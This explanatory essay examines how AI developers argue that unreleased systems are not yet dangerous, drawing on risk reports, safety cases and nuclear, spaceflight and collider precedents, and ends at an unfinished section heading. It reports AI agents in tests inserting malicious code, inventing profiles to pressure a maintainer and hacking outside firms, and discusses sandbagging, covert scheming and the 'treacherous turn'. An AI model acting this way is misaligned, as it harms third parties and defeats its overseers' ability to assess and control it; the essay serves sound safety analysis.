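# How AI developers argue that a system under construction is not yet dangerous

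## What the claim "not yet dangerous" says and what it must show

Companies that build advanced AI systems train, test and use them in-house before anyone outside has examined them. A common defence is that the system cannot yet do the things that would make it a danger to the world. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) makes this argument about Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time. It considers the danger that AI will take over research and development, above all research on AI itself, and advance technology faster than anyone can manage. The report puts the risk of a catastrophe by this route at "very low, due to the capability limitations noted above". Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate such work fully, and that this was enough to treat the risk as low "for the time being".

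The judgement rests almost entirely on what the model could not do. Employees were already using Opus 4.6 heavily to write code and produce data, sometimes with no human operator involved. For this danger, Anthropic argued that it did not yet have a model able to automate its research, rather than that its safeguards would hold back such a model.

### From training run to release

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the developer builds it by adjusting them. In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but is a poor assistant, so the developer trains it further, both by having people or other models grade its answers and by training it on tasks such as programming problems. The developer tests the model, then gives it to employees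 for real work (internal use), and then releases it to customers or the public.

The stages overlap. Anthropic surveyed 16 of its technical staff about Opus 4.6, and some of their experience was with versions other than the finished one. A model may also never reach the last stage. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model, "Model 2", that was somewhat stronger than its best public model. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was using it heavily for coding and data generation and had no plans to release it.

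A model can cause harm outside the company before anyone outside can use it. Thieves can copy its weights as soon as they exist. A model with access to the company's own systems could plant hidden flaws in code or corrupt the training data of its successors, and Anthropic lists both among the routes to catastrophe that it assesses. Testing has already done harm, on a small scale. In a letter to Anthropic of August 2026, the office of US Representative Greg Casar described a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model targeted real people and organisations. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented online profiles to pressure the project's maintainer. Anthropic also found three cases in which its models had hacked outside companies during its own tests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic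 Risk Report* (2026), pointed out that the company had noticed none of them until events at OpenAI, its main rival, prompted it to review its records.

### Safety policies, thresholds, risk reports and safety cases

Several developers have published safety policies, which set out how they will handle catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. Most of these policies, including Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), are voluntary. Anthropic's policy centres on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer holds that stronger safeguards become necessary. Anthropic will treat the threshold for automated research as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. A developer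 may also set a lower early-warning threshold, so that it has time to act before a model reaches the main one. An earlier version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed Anthropic to deploy a model if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if the company had the stronger safeguards in place.

A risk report applies the policy to the models a company has. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months, describing what its models can do, what safeguards it has and how much risk remains. The reports cover internal models if these add significantly to certain risks. Outsiders sometimes review the reports, on terms that vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. They had only the internal version of the August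 2026 report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of their review, though it removed nothing.

A safety case is a stricter document, which British regulators first adopted for nuclear power in 1965. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe when used in a stated way. It must include its objective, arguments and evidence, and the conditions under which they hold. One objective they sketch is a chance below one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people. The system is assumed to be unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. A company can follow its safety policy fully and still lack a safety case, because it must also show why a system below the policy's thresholds is safe.

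### Four ways to argue that a system is safe

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the available arguments into four kinds:

- **Inability:** the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power.
- **Control:** it might be able to, but monitoring and restrictions prevent it.
- **Trustworthiness:** it could, but it reliably behaves as its makers intend.
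- **Deference:** AI advisers at least as credible as human experts vouch for it.

They expect developers to rely on these four arguments roughly in that order as systems grow more powerful. "Not yet dangerous" is an inability argument. The other three matter here mainly because a developer can turn to them once a system is too capable for an inability argument.

Arguing from inability is attractive because the argument holds even when safeguards lapse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months, up to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations. The lapse was harmless if the model behind those conversations could not have helped anyone build such a weapon; otherwise, the company was relying on the contractors' good intentions. Inability can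 also matter when a developer offers other arguments. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the case about misaligned models (models acting against their makers' intentions) uses monitoring and tests of the models' behaviour, but its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to scheme without anyone noticing. As Mowshowitz observed, the company accepts that many of its other claims would fail if that one were false.

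### Three premises

Stripped down, an inability argument has three premises:

1. Causing the harm requires a certain ability, C.
2. The system lacks C.
3. The system will go on lacking C until the next check.

Clymer and colleagues list more steps, but these fall under the same headings. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute later adapted the list into a safety case template for cyberattacks. To find C, a team of testers works out how someone might bring about the catastrophe and designs harmless stand-in tasks that anyone following those plans would have to be able to do. The testers then train the model on these tasks and find that it still cannot do them. Finally, the developer argues that this will stay true for the whole "deployment window", the period for which the safety case is meant to hold.

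Each premise could be false on its own, so doubts about them add up. A developer with a 5 per cent doubt about each of the three premises may have as much as a 15 per cent doubt about the whole argument. This limits how much reassurance the argument can give, but it does not mean a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, because the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false.

The argument fails if the harm does not need C. In February 2026 Anthropic argued mainly that Opus 4.6 could not *fully* automate research. Yet the threshold it recommended to the whole industry, in the same document, also covered models that could "otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work. A model could double the pace of research without replacing any researchers. In its later policy, Anthropic gives the example of AI that normally advances each year by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power.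 Doubling the pace would bring two years' progress in one, equivalent to an 81-fold increase. The February evidence on acceleration was much weaker than the evidence on full automation. Anthropic's best estimate was that progress had been steady, but it had low confidence in that estimate. For new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, the company had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of help from an AI would matter most, which makes it hard to say what C is, let alone test for it. Clymer and colleagues see a related weakness in their own method, which works only if the testers are about as good at thinking of routes to catastrophe as the people who might try them.

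Even if C is the right ability, the system may already have it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 had been low. It also found it plausible that those models had by then crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. These findings are compatible, since a warning threshold is meant to be crossed while the risk is still low. But a developer can lose its grounds for the second premise without noticing. In biology, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below its threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

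The remaining premise concerns time. Even if a model's weights stay fixed, users may find better prompts and programmers may connect it to new tools. Someone may also train it further. Anthropic had deliberately removed some dangerous biological material from Opus 4.6's training data, but it conceded that a sophisticated thief with the weights could plausibly undo this by retraining the model. Buhl and colleagues suggest including a buffer for such changes in the safety case, for example a year of expected gains from better prompts and tools, and preparing a new case once the buffer is used up. Such a buffer protects a claim about only one model, while the public mostly wants to know about the company, which builds new ones. Between the risk reports of February and August 2026, Anthropic went from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, a larger jump than the one from Mythos to Model 2. What it had shown about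 Opus 4.6 in February may have remained true, but it no longer applied to the company's strongest system. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this. Once the company decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it must publish a separate analysis within 30 days, but that period doesn't start until the company makes the decision.

### Ruling out and failing to find

Most of the evidence for the second premise is that testers looked for the ability and did not find it. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely they were to find the ability if the model had it. A weak search can miss the ability, so failing to find it does not necessarily show that the model falls short of the threshold, which is what ruling it out requires.

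Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts a number on the difference. Write the chance that a model is dangerous as odds, dangerous against safe. After a test on which the model shows nothing alarming:

odds after = odds before × P(nothing shown, if dangerous) ÷ P(nothing shown, if safe)

Suppose a test would miss a dangerous model half the time and never raises a false alarm over a safe one. A clean result then multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 0.5 ÷ 1, which halves them. A developer who began with a 10 per cent suspicion, or odds of 1 to 9, ends at 1 to 18, or about 5 per cent. If the test missed only one dangerous model in a hundred, the same clean result would bring the odds to 1 to 900, or about 0.1 per cent. The difference comes from the test's miss rate, and to measure that directly a developer would need models already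 known to be dangerous.

Adding more weak tests helps less when they fail for the same reason. Seven clean results from tests that each miss half of all dangerous models would lower the developer's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 10 per cent to just under 0.1 per cent, but only if the tests fail independently. If the testers never found the right way to prompt the model, or the model deliberately underperformed, all seven tests share the same fault and together may provide little more evidence than one.

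Developers try to deal with this by fixing a score in advance, below which they will conclude that the model lacks the ability. On one of Anthropic's sets of research tasks, the threshold for matching an entry-level researcher was 0.6, a figure based on the task designer's judgement. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, which did not prove that it could do an entry-level researcher's job but meant that the test could no longer rule this out. Anthropic concluded from other evidence, including its staff survey, that the model could not do the job. By August, Axios reported, the company was less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. A developer that follows the safety-case rule presumes that its system is dangerous until it has shown otherwise, so it has to count an inconclusive test against itself. OpenAI did something like this in August, when it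 slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities.

Some of the most useful evidence that a model is not dangerous comes from public use, so it isn't available when a developer decides whether to begin internal use. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to commit sabotage and agreed that the risk was very low. It added that it would have been less sure if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

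Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who specialise in conventional safety engineering, complain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that AI developers build a system first and then call it safe because they cannot find anything wrong with it. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, and that tests are only part of the case. The comparison is a little hard on AI developers, who cannot yet specify a model's abilities as an engineer specifies the strength of a turbine blade. They do make some design decisions for safety, such as Anthropic's removal of biological material from the training data. Anthropic says this is also the part of the February case that someone who stole the weights might reverse.

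## Earlier assurances in nuclear physics, particle physics and spaceflight

Physicists and rocket engineers have often had to argue that something they were about to switch on would not cause a disaster. Some of their calculations survive, and enough time has passed to see which arguments were sound. People in AI already cite these cases as precedents. Commenting on a 2026 petition called "Pacing the Frontier", the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao compared the race in AI to the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. According to Zhao, its scientists thought they might set the atmosphere on fire and tested the bomb anyway. The physicists had better reasons for going ahead than Zhao's account suggests, though not quite as good as some of their defenders believe.

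### Igniting the atmosphere

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller raised the fear that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and that the energy released would make neighbouring nuclei fuse too, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at the Los Alamos laboratory, estimated that the chance was very low. Wiescher and Langanke recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024) that Robert Oppenheimer took the question to the physicist Arthur Compton that summer, and that the two concluded they needed further experiments to be sure. Yet when the Manhattan Project exploded its first bomb, in the Trinity test of July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

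Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote the argument out in a secret report, LA-602, a year after the test. They asked whether there was any temperature at which air would gain energy from fusion faster than it lost it. The main loss comes from electrons, which give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei in very hot gas. Air is transparent to these rays, so their energy escapes. The three physicists compared the two rates:

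safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain

The reaction can keep itself going only if this number falls below 1.

Since they had no measurements of nitrogen fusion, they made the worst-case assumptions that nuclei fused whenever they collided with enough energy and that each fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts, more than most would. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a reply to Zhao on the forum LessWrong, explains the result. At lower temperatures, air loses energy thousands of times faster than it gains it. This ratio, the safety factor, shrinks as the temperature rises but never drops below 1.6. The calculation leaves out a second kind of radiation loss, which would raise that figure.

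The factor falls to 1.6 only at many billions of degrees, while a bomb heats the air to a few million. To start a chain reaction, the bomb would also have to heat a sphere of air about 57 metres in radius, because the particles carrying the energy would escape from a smaller one. The Trinity bomb fell short of this by a factor of about a hundred million.

LA-602 therefore contains two arguments, and only the second depends on the size of the bomb. This dependence mattered because later bombs were much larger. Trinity released the energy of about 20 kilotons of TNT, and the Soviet "Tsar Bomba" of 1961 released 50 megatons, about 2,500 times as much. Wiescher and Langanke report that the fear persisted throughout the weapons tests. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion rates, without telling the young physicists who used it what the measurements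 were for. Fusion proved less likely than Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had assumed.

Bethe also made a separate public argument, based on the stars, in a 1946 article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* republished in 2020. Even at 20 million degrees, the most likely reaction between hydrogen nuclei would take billions of years to use up a star's hydrogen, which is at least 10<sup>17</sup> times too slow for an explosion.

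Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* slightly overstates the case in saying that physicists already knew before Trinity that ignition was impossible. Even a year later, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller admitted to an "absence of satisfactory experimental foundations", could not exclude "some other less simple mode of burning", and called for further work. But they handled their ignorance well. Where they lacked a number, they used the most dangerous value they could defend, so that what they didn't know counted against a finding of safety.

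### Chicago Pile-1

Enrico Fermi's group, which built the first nuclear reactor, could measure how close the reactor was to a chain reaction, which was better than relying on a worst-case calculation. In late 1942 the group stacked graphite bricks, many holding lumps of uranium, in a court under the stands of the University of Chicago's sports field. According to the Nuclear Museum, the project chose this site, in the middle of a campus, after Fermi gave assurances that an accident was very unlikely.

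A neutron that splits a uranium nucleus releases more neutrons, which may split other nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. Some neutrons leak out through the surface, and a larger pile loses a smaller share of them, so k rises as the builders add layers. While k is below 1, every chain dies out. But each stray neutron that the uranium gives off by itself still leads to k more, then k², and so on, so that the pile multiplies the strays by

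M = 1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

The pile multiplies its source neutrons 10 times at k = 0.90, 20 times at 0.95 and 100 times at 0.99. Because this multiplication, M, climbs more and more steeply, it is hard to judge from M how near the pile is to the critical point, k = 1, where the chain reaction sustains itself. The reciprocal, 1/M, is much easier to read because it equals 1 − k, so it falls from 0.10 to 0.05 to 0.01 and reaches zero at the critical point. Builders can plot 1/M as they build and extend the line to see where it will reach zero while the pile is still harmless.

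Fermi's group had to adjust for the fact that a bigger pile also holds more uranium and so more stray neutrons. It measured the activity, A, that neutrons induced in a piece of indium foil near the centre, and divided the square of the pile's effective radius, R², by it. This ratio also falls to zero at the critical point. Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, gave the readings, some of which appear here with a forecast worked out from them:

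| Layers built | Activity A | R²/A | Forecast of the critical layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | – |
| 25 | 148 | 270 | 47.5 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 49.5 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53.0 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54.3 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 55.8 |

Each forecast is the layer at which a straight line through that row's ratio and the ratio in the row above reaches zero. The true critical point was at about the 56th layer. The early forecasts erred on the safe side by being too low, and later ones were more accurate as the pile grew.

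The group needed these readings because its design estimates were wrong. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account, records that the pile became critical at three quarters of the height that "the most cautious estimates" called for. The caution was about whether the pile would work at all, and it made the plan less safe, because builders who followed the plan without taking readings would have passed the critical point without knowing it. Fermi traced the error to earlier experiments that had underestimated the multiplication factor by only about 0.003 or 0.004.

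The group could also stop the reaction. Well before the critical layer, it slid strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, into slots in the pile and took them out once a day for a reading. Any one strip could keep the pile below critical. Weights would automatically pull in two further safety rods if the neutron count passed a set limit.

The Nuclear Museum recounts that on 2 December, with 57 layers in place, Fermi had the last strip drawn out another 12 inches and told Compton, "Now it will become self-sustaining", which it did. With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006. The reaction doubled in strength only about once a minute, because a small share of the neutrons from fission emerge late. At roughly half a watt, the automatic device pulled in the safety rods and shut the pile down.

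### Castle Bravo

Bomb designers cannot bring a bomb to full power gradually. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb with a new kind of fuel at Bikini in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons and the actual yield as 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

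Most accounts trace the error to the lithium in the fuel. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* puts the share of lithium-6, the form the designers counted on, at 40 per cent. In the usual account, they treated the rest, lithium-7, as inert, but fast neutrons can break it up and produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes Bravo as a case in which the physicists understood the theory but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy.

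Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, say that this explanation is false, although internal documents at Los Alamos, where they work, had repeated it. Physicists did know little about lithium-7 at the time, and their estimate of how readily it produces tritium rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But in calculations that Bates led at Los Alamos using modern codes, the lithium-7 reactions did not add much to the yield, and colleagues at the Livermore laboratory got similar results in an independent check. Bates and Chadwick suspect other faults in the original calculations, perhaps in the figures for how materials behave under extreme pressure, and think that the real reason may never be known.

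The Bravo calculation was still confident and wrong by a factor of two. If anything, the correction makes the case more worrying, because for decades a designer who had fixed the lithium-7 figures could have wrongly believed that the cause of the accident was gone. AI developers run the same risk when they explain a surprise after the event and repair the fault they have found.

### Challenger

Managers of the US space shuttle misread their extensive experience with it. In January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board, when hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official inquiry, compares estimates of the chance of such a loss from within the space agency, NASA. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100,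 while managers put it at 1 in 100,000, which would mean expecting to lose one shuttle in 300 years of daily launches.

For the main engines alone, Feynman collected four estimates of the chance of failure:

| Who gave the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne | 1 in 10,000 |
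| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

AI companies that survey their own staff about a model's abilities also have to decide whose answers to trust. Feynman relied on the record of past failures. The shuttle's engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with 13 of those failures in the first half. Feynman guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each mission ran the engines for 500 seconds, so the risk was about 1 in 500 for each engine on each flight, not counting faults that engineers knew about but had not fixed. Solid-fuel rockets in general had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 flights. Feynman thought that great care might reduce that rate to a little under 1 in 100, and each shuttle had two such boosters.

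The managers pointed to the 24 successful flights before Challenger's last launch. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was almost 100 per cent if the true risk was 1 in 100,000 per flight, and still 79 per cent if it was 1 in 100. By Bayes' rule, the clean record should therefore have moved anyone's opinion only slightly towards the managers' view. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions and two were lost, a rate of about 1 in 68.

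Earlier flights had also shown signs of danger. On some, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints, in one case to a third of the ring's radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode at all. He argued that if a crack runs a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the bridge has no safety factor left, because something is happening that its builders did not foresee and cannot predict. Officials did have a formula for the erosion, but they had fitted it to past data, and some of the real values were twice what it predicted.

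Something similar happened with the turbine blades in the main engines. At first NASA required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the time it wanted to approve. Then cracks began to appear in the blades, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit, although the old rule would have set it at half that or less. Finally it redefined failure as a blade breaking completely, not just cracking, and by that definition no engine had yet failed.

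Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded the limit on one of Anthropic's research tests. Anthropic did not change its conclusion about the model, but it kept the limit unchanged, which is more honest than changing what counts as failure.

### Colliders and the chance that the argument is wrong

Particle colliders smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Before Brookhaven National Laboratory started its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), some people feared that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself until it had converted the whole Earth. The main reply was that similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can reach, without destroying them.

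The comparison with cosmic rays has a gap, because debris from a cosmic-ray collision flies off at great speed, while a collider could leave its products nearly at rest. A group of physicists closed this gap by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any strange matter from these collisions would slow down, fall into new stars and blow them up, so the number of exploding stars that astronomers see limits how often this can happen. The group concluded that the chance of disaster was below 2 in a billion for each year that RHIC ran.

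Ord and colleagues point out that such a figure is only the chance of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the argument's being sound. Then the chance that matters is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose that there is one chance in a thousand that the argument has a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it does. Then

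P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

or just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. One in a thousand is not an especially gloomy guess about mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite a study of medical journals which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would face retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones.

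The safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed. The risk of disaster from a flawed argument would then exceed the published limit of 2 in a billion, unless the chance of disaster given a flaw was below about 7 in 10 million.

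In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the argument from the Earth's survival. Survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody would be around to observe a planet that had not survived. Correcting for this lowered the estimated limit on the risk further, to under one in a trillion per year. Nobody could have known before finding the flaw that it did not hide a danger.

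One objection to Ord and colleagues is that an error is as likely to have made the risk estimate too high as too low. They reply that an estimate already close to zero can rise much further than it can fall. Another objection is that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since no proof that dropping it is harmless can be perfect either. They answer that nobody can think of a way for a pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it seems no more dangerous than holding it.

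P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, is harder to estimate, and nobody has a good method for doing so. A physicist could fairly say that one in a thousand is far too high for a collider, because a flawed safety argument doesn't make the collider dangerous. The formula is therefore of little use for estimating the real risk, but it is much better at showing when a claim is too strong for the argument behind it. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke at Oxford of probabilities below 10<sup>-40</sup>, but no human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small.

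A better remedy is a second argument that does not depend on the first. Mangano and Steven Giddings gave such backup arguments for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, where people feared that collisions would create black holes. They argued that any such black hole would evaporate at once. If it lasted instead, it would very probably keep an electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the Earth and harmed it. If that was wrong too, either a black hole would need longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument can hold even if the one before it fails, as long as they don't share a mistake.

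The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose an inability argument has a 15 per cent chance of being unsound, and the developer has adopted the objective that Buhl and colleagues sketched, a yearly chance of disaster below 1 in 10 million. Even if disaster is impossible when the argument is sound, the developer meets the objective only if an unsound argument leaves a yearly chance of disaster below about 1 in 1.5 million. The developer would need separate evidence for that, for example that its safeguards would work even if the model had the ability.

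### What the sound arguments had

Of these cases, Fermi's group had the strongest grounds for its assurance about Chicago Pile-1, for three reasons. A known law related the group's measurements to the risk of a runaway chain reaction. As the group built the pile, it measured how far the pile was from criticality and could see when its estimates were wrong. It also had a way to stop the reaction, which it had tested before it was needed.

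The physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere knew the relevant physical law and had calculated a very large safety margin, but they depended entirely on that margin because they could not have stopped the fire once it started. NASA could have stopped by not launching, but it did not really understand the O-ring erosion, so its "safety factor of three" did not measure how close the seals were to failing. An AI developer can also stop, at least while a model remains on its own computers. But it has no equivalent of 1/M, the measurement that falls towards zero as a nuclear reactor approaches criticality. Test scores and trends show that models are becoming more capable, but nobody yet knows the score at which the danger begins.

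## The argument that the system is unfinished

A developer can argue that a system under construction is harmless because it isn't finished. It may not yet have long-term memory, the ability to plan, or a connection to the outside world, and the developer reasons that it can't do serious harm without the missing part. A looser version of the argument is that the system is only a research prototype, which a few employees use and no customer will ever see. For most of the history of AI, this was so obviously right that hardly anyone bothered to say it.

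### Eurisko

In 1976 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began writing Eurisko, a program made up of rules of thumb, including some for changing its own rules. It reportedly became champion of a wargame about starship fleets and designed good integrated circuits. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, thought somebody should have worried before switching Eurisko on. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he wrote that Lenat had taken "a real (albeit tiny) risk" of a hard takeoff, in which a program improves itself so quickly that it passes human intelligence before anyone can respond.

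Yudkowsky did not think Eurisko had come close. He complained that "the sole safeguard was the impossibility of a hard takeoff", and that nobody had checked whether it was impossible. The physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere had at least written a paper. Lenat could not easily have written one, because there was no theory of self-improving programs to calculate with. Other people had little chance of checking for themselves, because Lenat had turned down requests for the source code. When members of the forum LessWrong discussed rebuilding the program, in *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), one of them could not work out its main loop after half an hour with Lenat's most detailed papers.

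Yudkowsky also proposed a simple precaution. If a self-improving program normally makes 1,000 improvements to itself a day, its programmers can add a counter that saves the program's state, shuts the program down and pages them if it makes 50,000 in 24 hours. Yudkowsky admitted that the counter would miss a program that made a few very good improvements, but running it takes almost no resources. Like the automatic safety rods in Fermi's reactor, it can still work when the builders are wrong about what they have built.

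In the 2009 discussion, one commenter defended the unfinished-system argument by citing a well-regarded 2005 machine-learning paper whose test problem was a simulated monkey in a five-by-five-square playroom with a light switch and a bell. The commenter did not expect the monkey to break out and take over the world. Another replied that apes and humans have very similar brains but very different effects on the world, so some team might get a sudden jump by combining existing methods in the right way.

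Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had argued over the same point a year before, in a debate later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky suggested that general intelligence might be like a machine "that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added". The evidence was the short evolutionary distance between chimpanzees and people, which Yudkowsky called only a light suggestion because evolution had had time to make many changes. Even without a new component, a program that was improving itself very slowly might speed up once it got more computers, just as adding uranium to a pile can make it critical without changing the reactions involved.

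Hanson's counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s built computer tools partly to build better tools. The team introduced the mouse and an early form of hypertext, but it never gained a large lead over everyone else, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought that powerful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. If he is right, an unfinished AI is missing many things, and its developers will see it become dangerous gradually. But if Yudkowsky is right, a system that is only one part short of being dangerous can still look harmless.

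### Learning from weak systems

Ben Goertzel, who ran an AI company called Novamente, saw the weakness of early systems as a reason to build them. Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute, held that an advanced AI without a provably safe design would probably undergo a hard takeoff and end up with no regard for human values. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), Goertzel accepted that this conclusion followed from its premises, but he rejected the premises and complained that he had never found a clear argument for them. He wanted researchers to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot servants, study how they behaved, and develop a theory of machine ethics from the results.

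In the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, wrote that he and Goertzel agreed that advanced AI was "a potential existential risk". But Goertzel thought early systems would be too weak to do much damage, and that people would learn from them what they needed to know about later ones.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued against the second half of this view in *Superintelligence* (2014). Suppose developers keep an AI in a closed environment and let it out only if it behaves well. An AI with bad goals, if it understands its position, will also behave well in order to get out. Bostrom called its later change in behaviour a "treacherous turn". Good behaviour in confinement is about as likely from a dangerous system as from a safe one, so by Bayes' rule, observing it barely changes the odds that the system is safe.

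Bostrom's argument applies only to a system that can tell when people are watching it and plan accordingly. An artificial toddler could not do this, so its behaviour would be sincere, though it might reveal little about its more capable successors. Someone on Goertzel's side could add that a system must first go through a stage when it deceives people badly, and that its developers would catch it then. That seems reasonable if the developers are looking for deception and stop when they find it.

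### When a missing part makes a system safe

Bostrom's objection does not touch the claim that the weak system is harmless while it is weak. For that claim to hold because the system is unfinished, three things must be true:

- The harm cannot happen without the missing part.
- The developer knows that the part is missing.
- Nothing else will supply it, whether tools, other AI agents or further training.

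Chicago Pile-1 met all of these conditions when it was half-built. Only more layers could make it critical, and Fermi's group knew how far the pile was from criticality and added the layers itself.

AI developers have difficulty showing that a system is not yet dangerous because it is unfinished. The system may lack an impressive ability that the harm doesn't require, just as a thief who can't pick locks can still walk in through an open door. Developers know which tools they have not connected, but they don't install abilities one by one. Abilities emerge from training, and developers discover them afterwards by testing. Some of the parts that look most clearly absent, such as internet access, are missing only from the model's surroundings, and one badly configured machine can supply them.

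The looser argument, that the system is only a prototype, is also weak because "prototype" describes a company's plans for a model rather than the model's abilities. Most of those abilities come from pretraining and later training on tasks, but companies usually add many of the safeguards, such as filters on user requests and monitors that can block an action, only when they release the model. An unfinished model can therefore have nearly all the abilities of the finished product without those safeguards, which makes it more dangerous.

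METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025 that most companies' safety policies treated an AI model like a car or a children's toy, which mainly endangers its user and so only needs a test just before sale. METR thought dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology were better comparisons, because laboratories have to secure these long before anyone uses them. Apart from theft and misuse by employees, its main worry was that an AI might pursue goals its makers had not intended, possibly during training. METR wanted companies to test for dangerous abilities earlier, at the latest before many employees began using a model. It has since tested unreleased models itself. In *Landmark new METR report*, Wiblin describes a tester who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing an evil Claude that was trying to run copies of itself without permission.

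A model can do harm while it is being tested for dangerous abilities, which complicates METR's advice. This problem became obvious in July 2026.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

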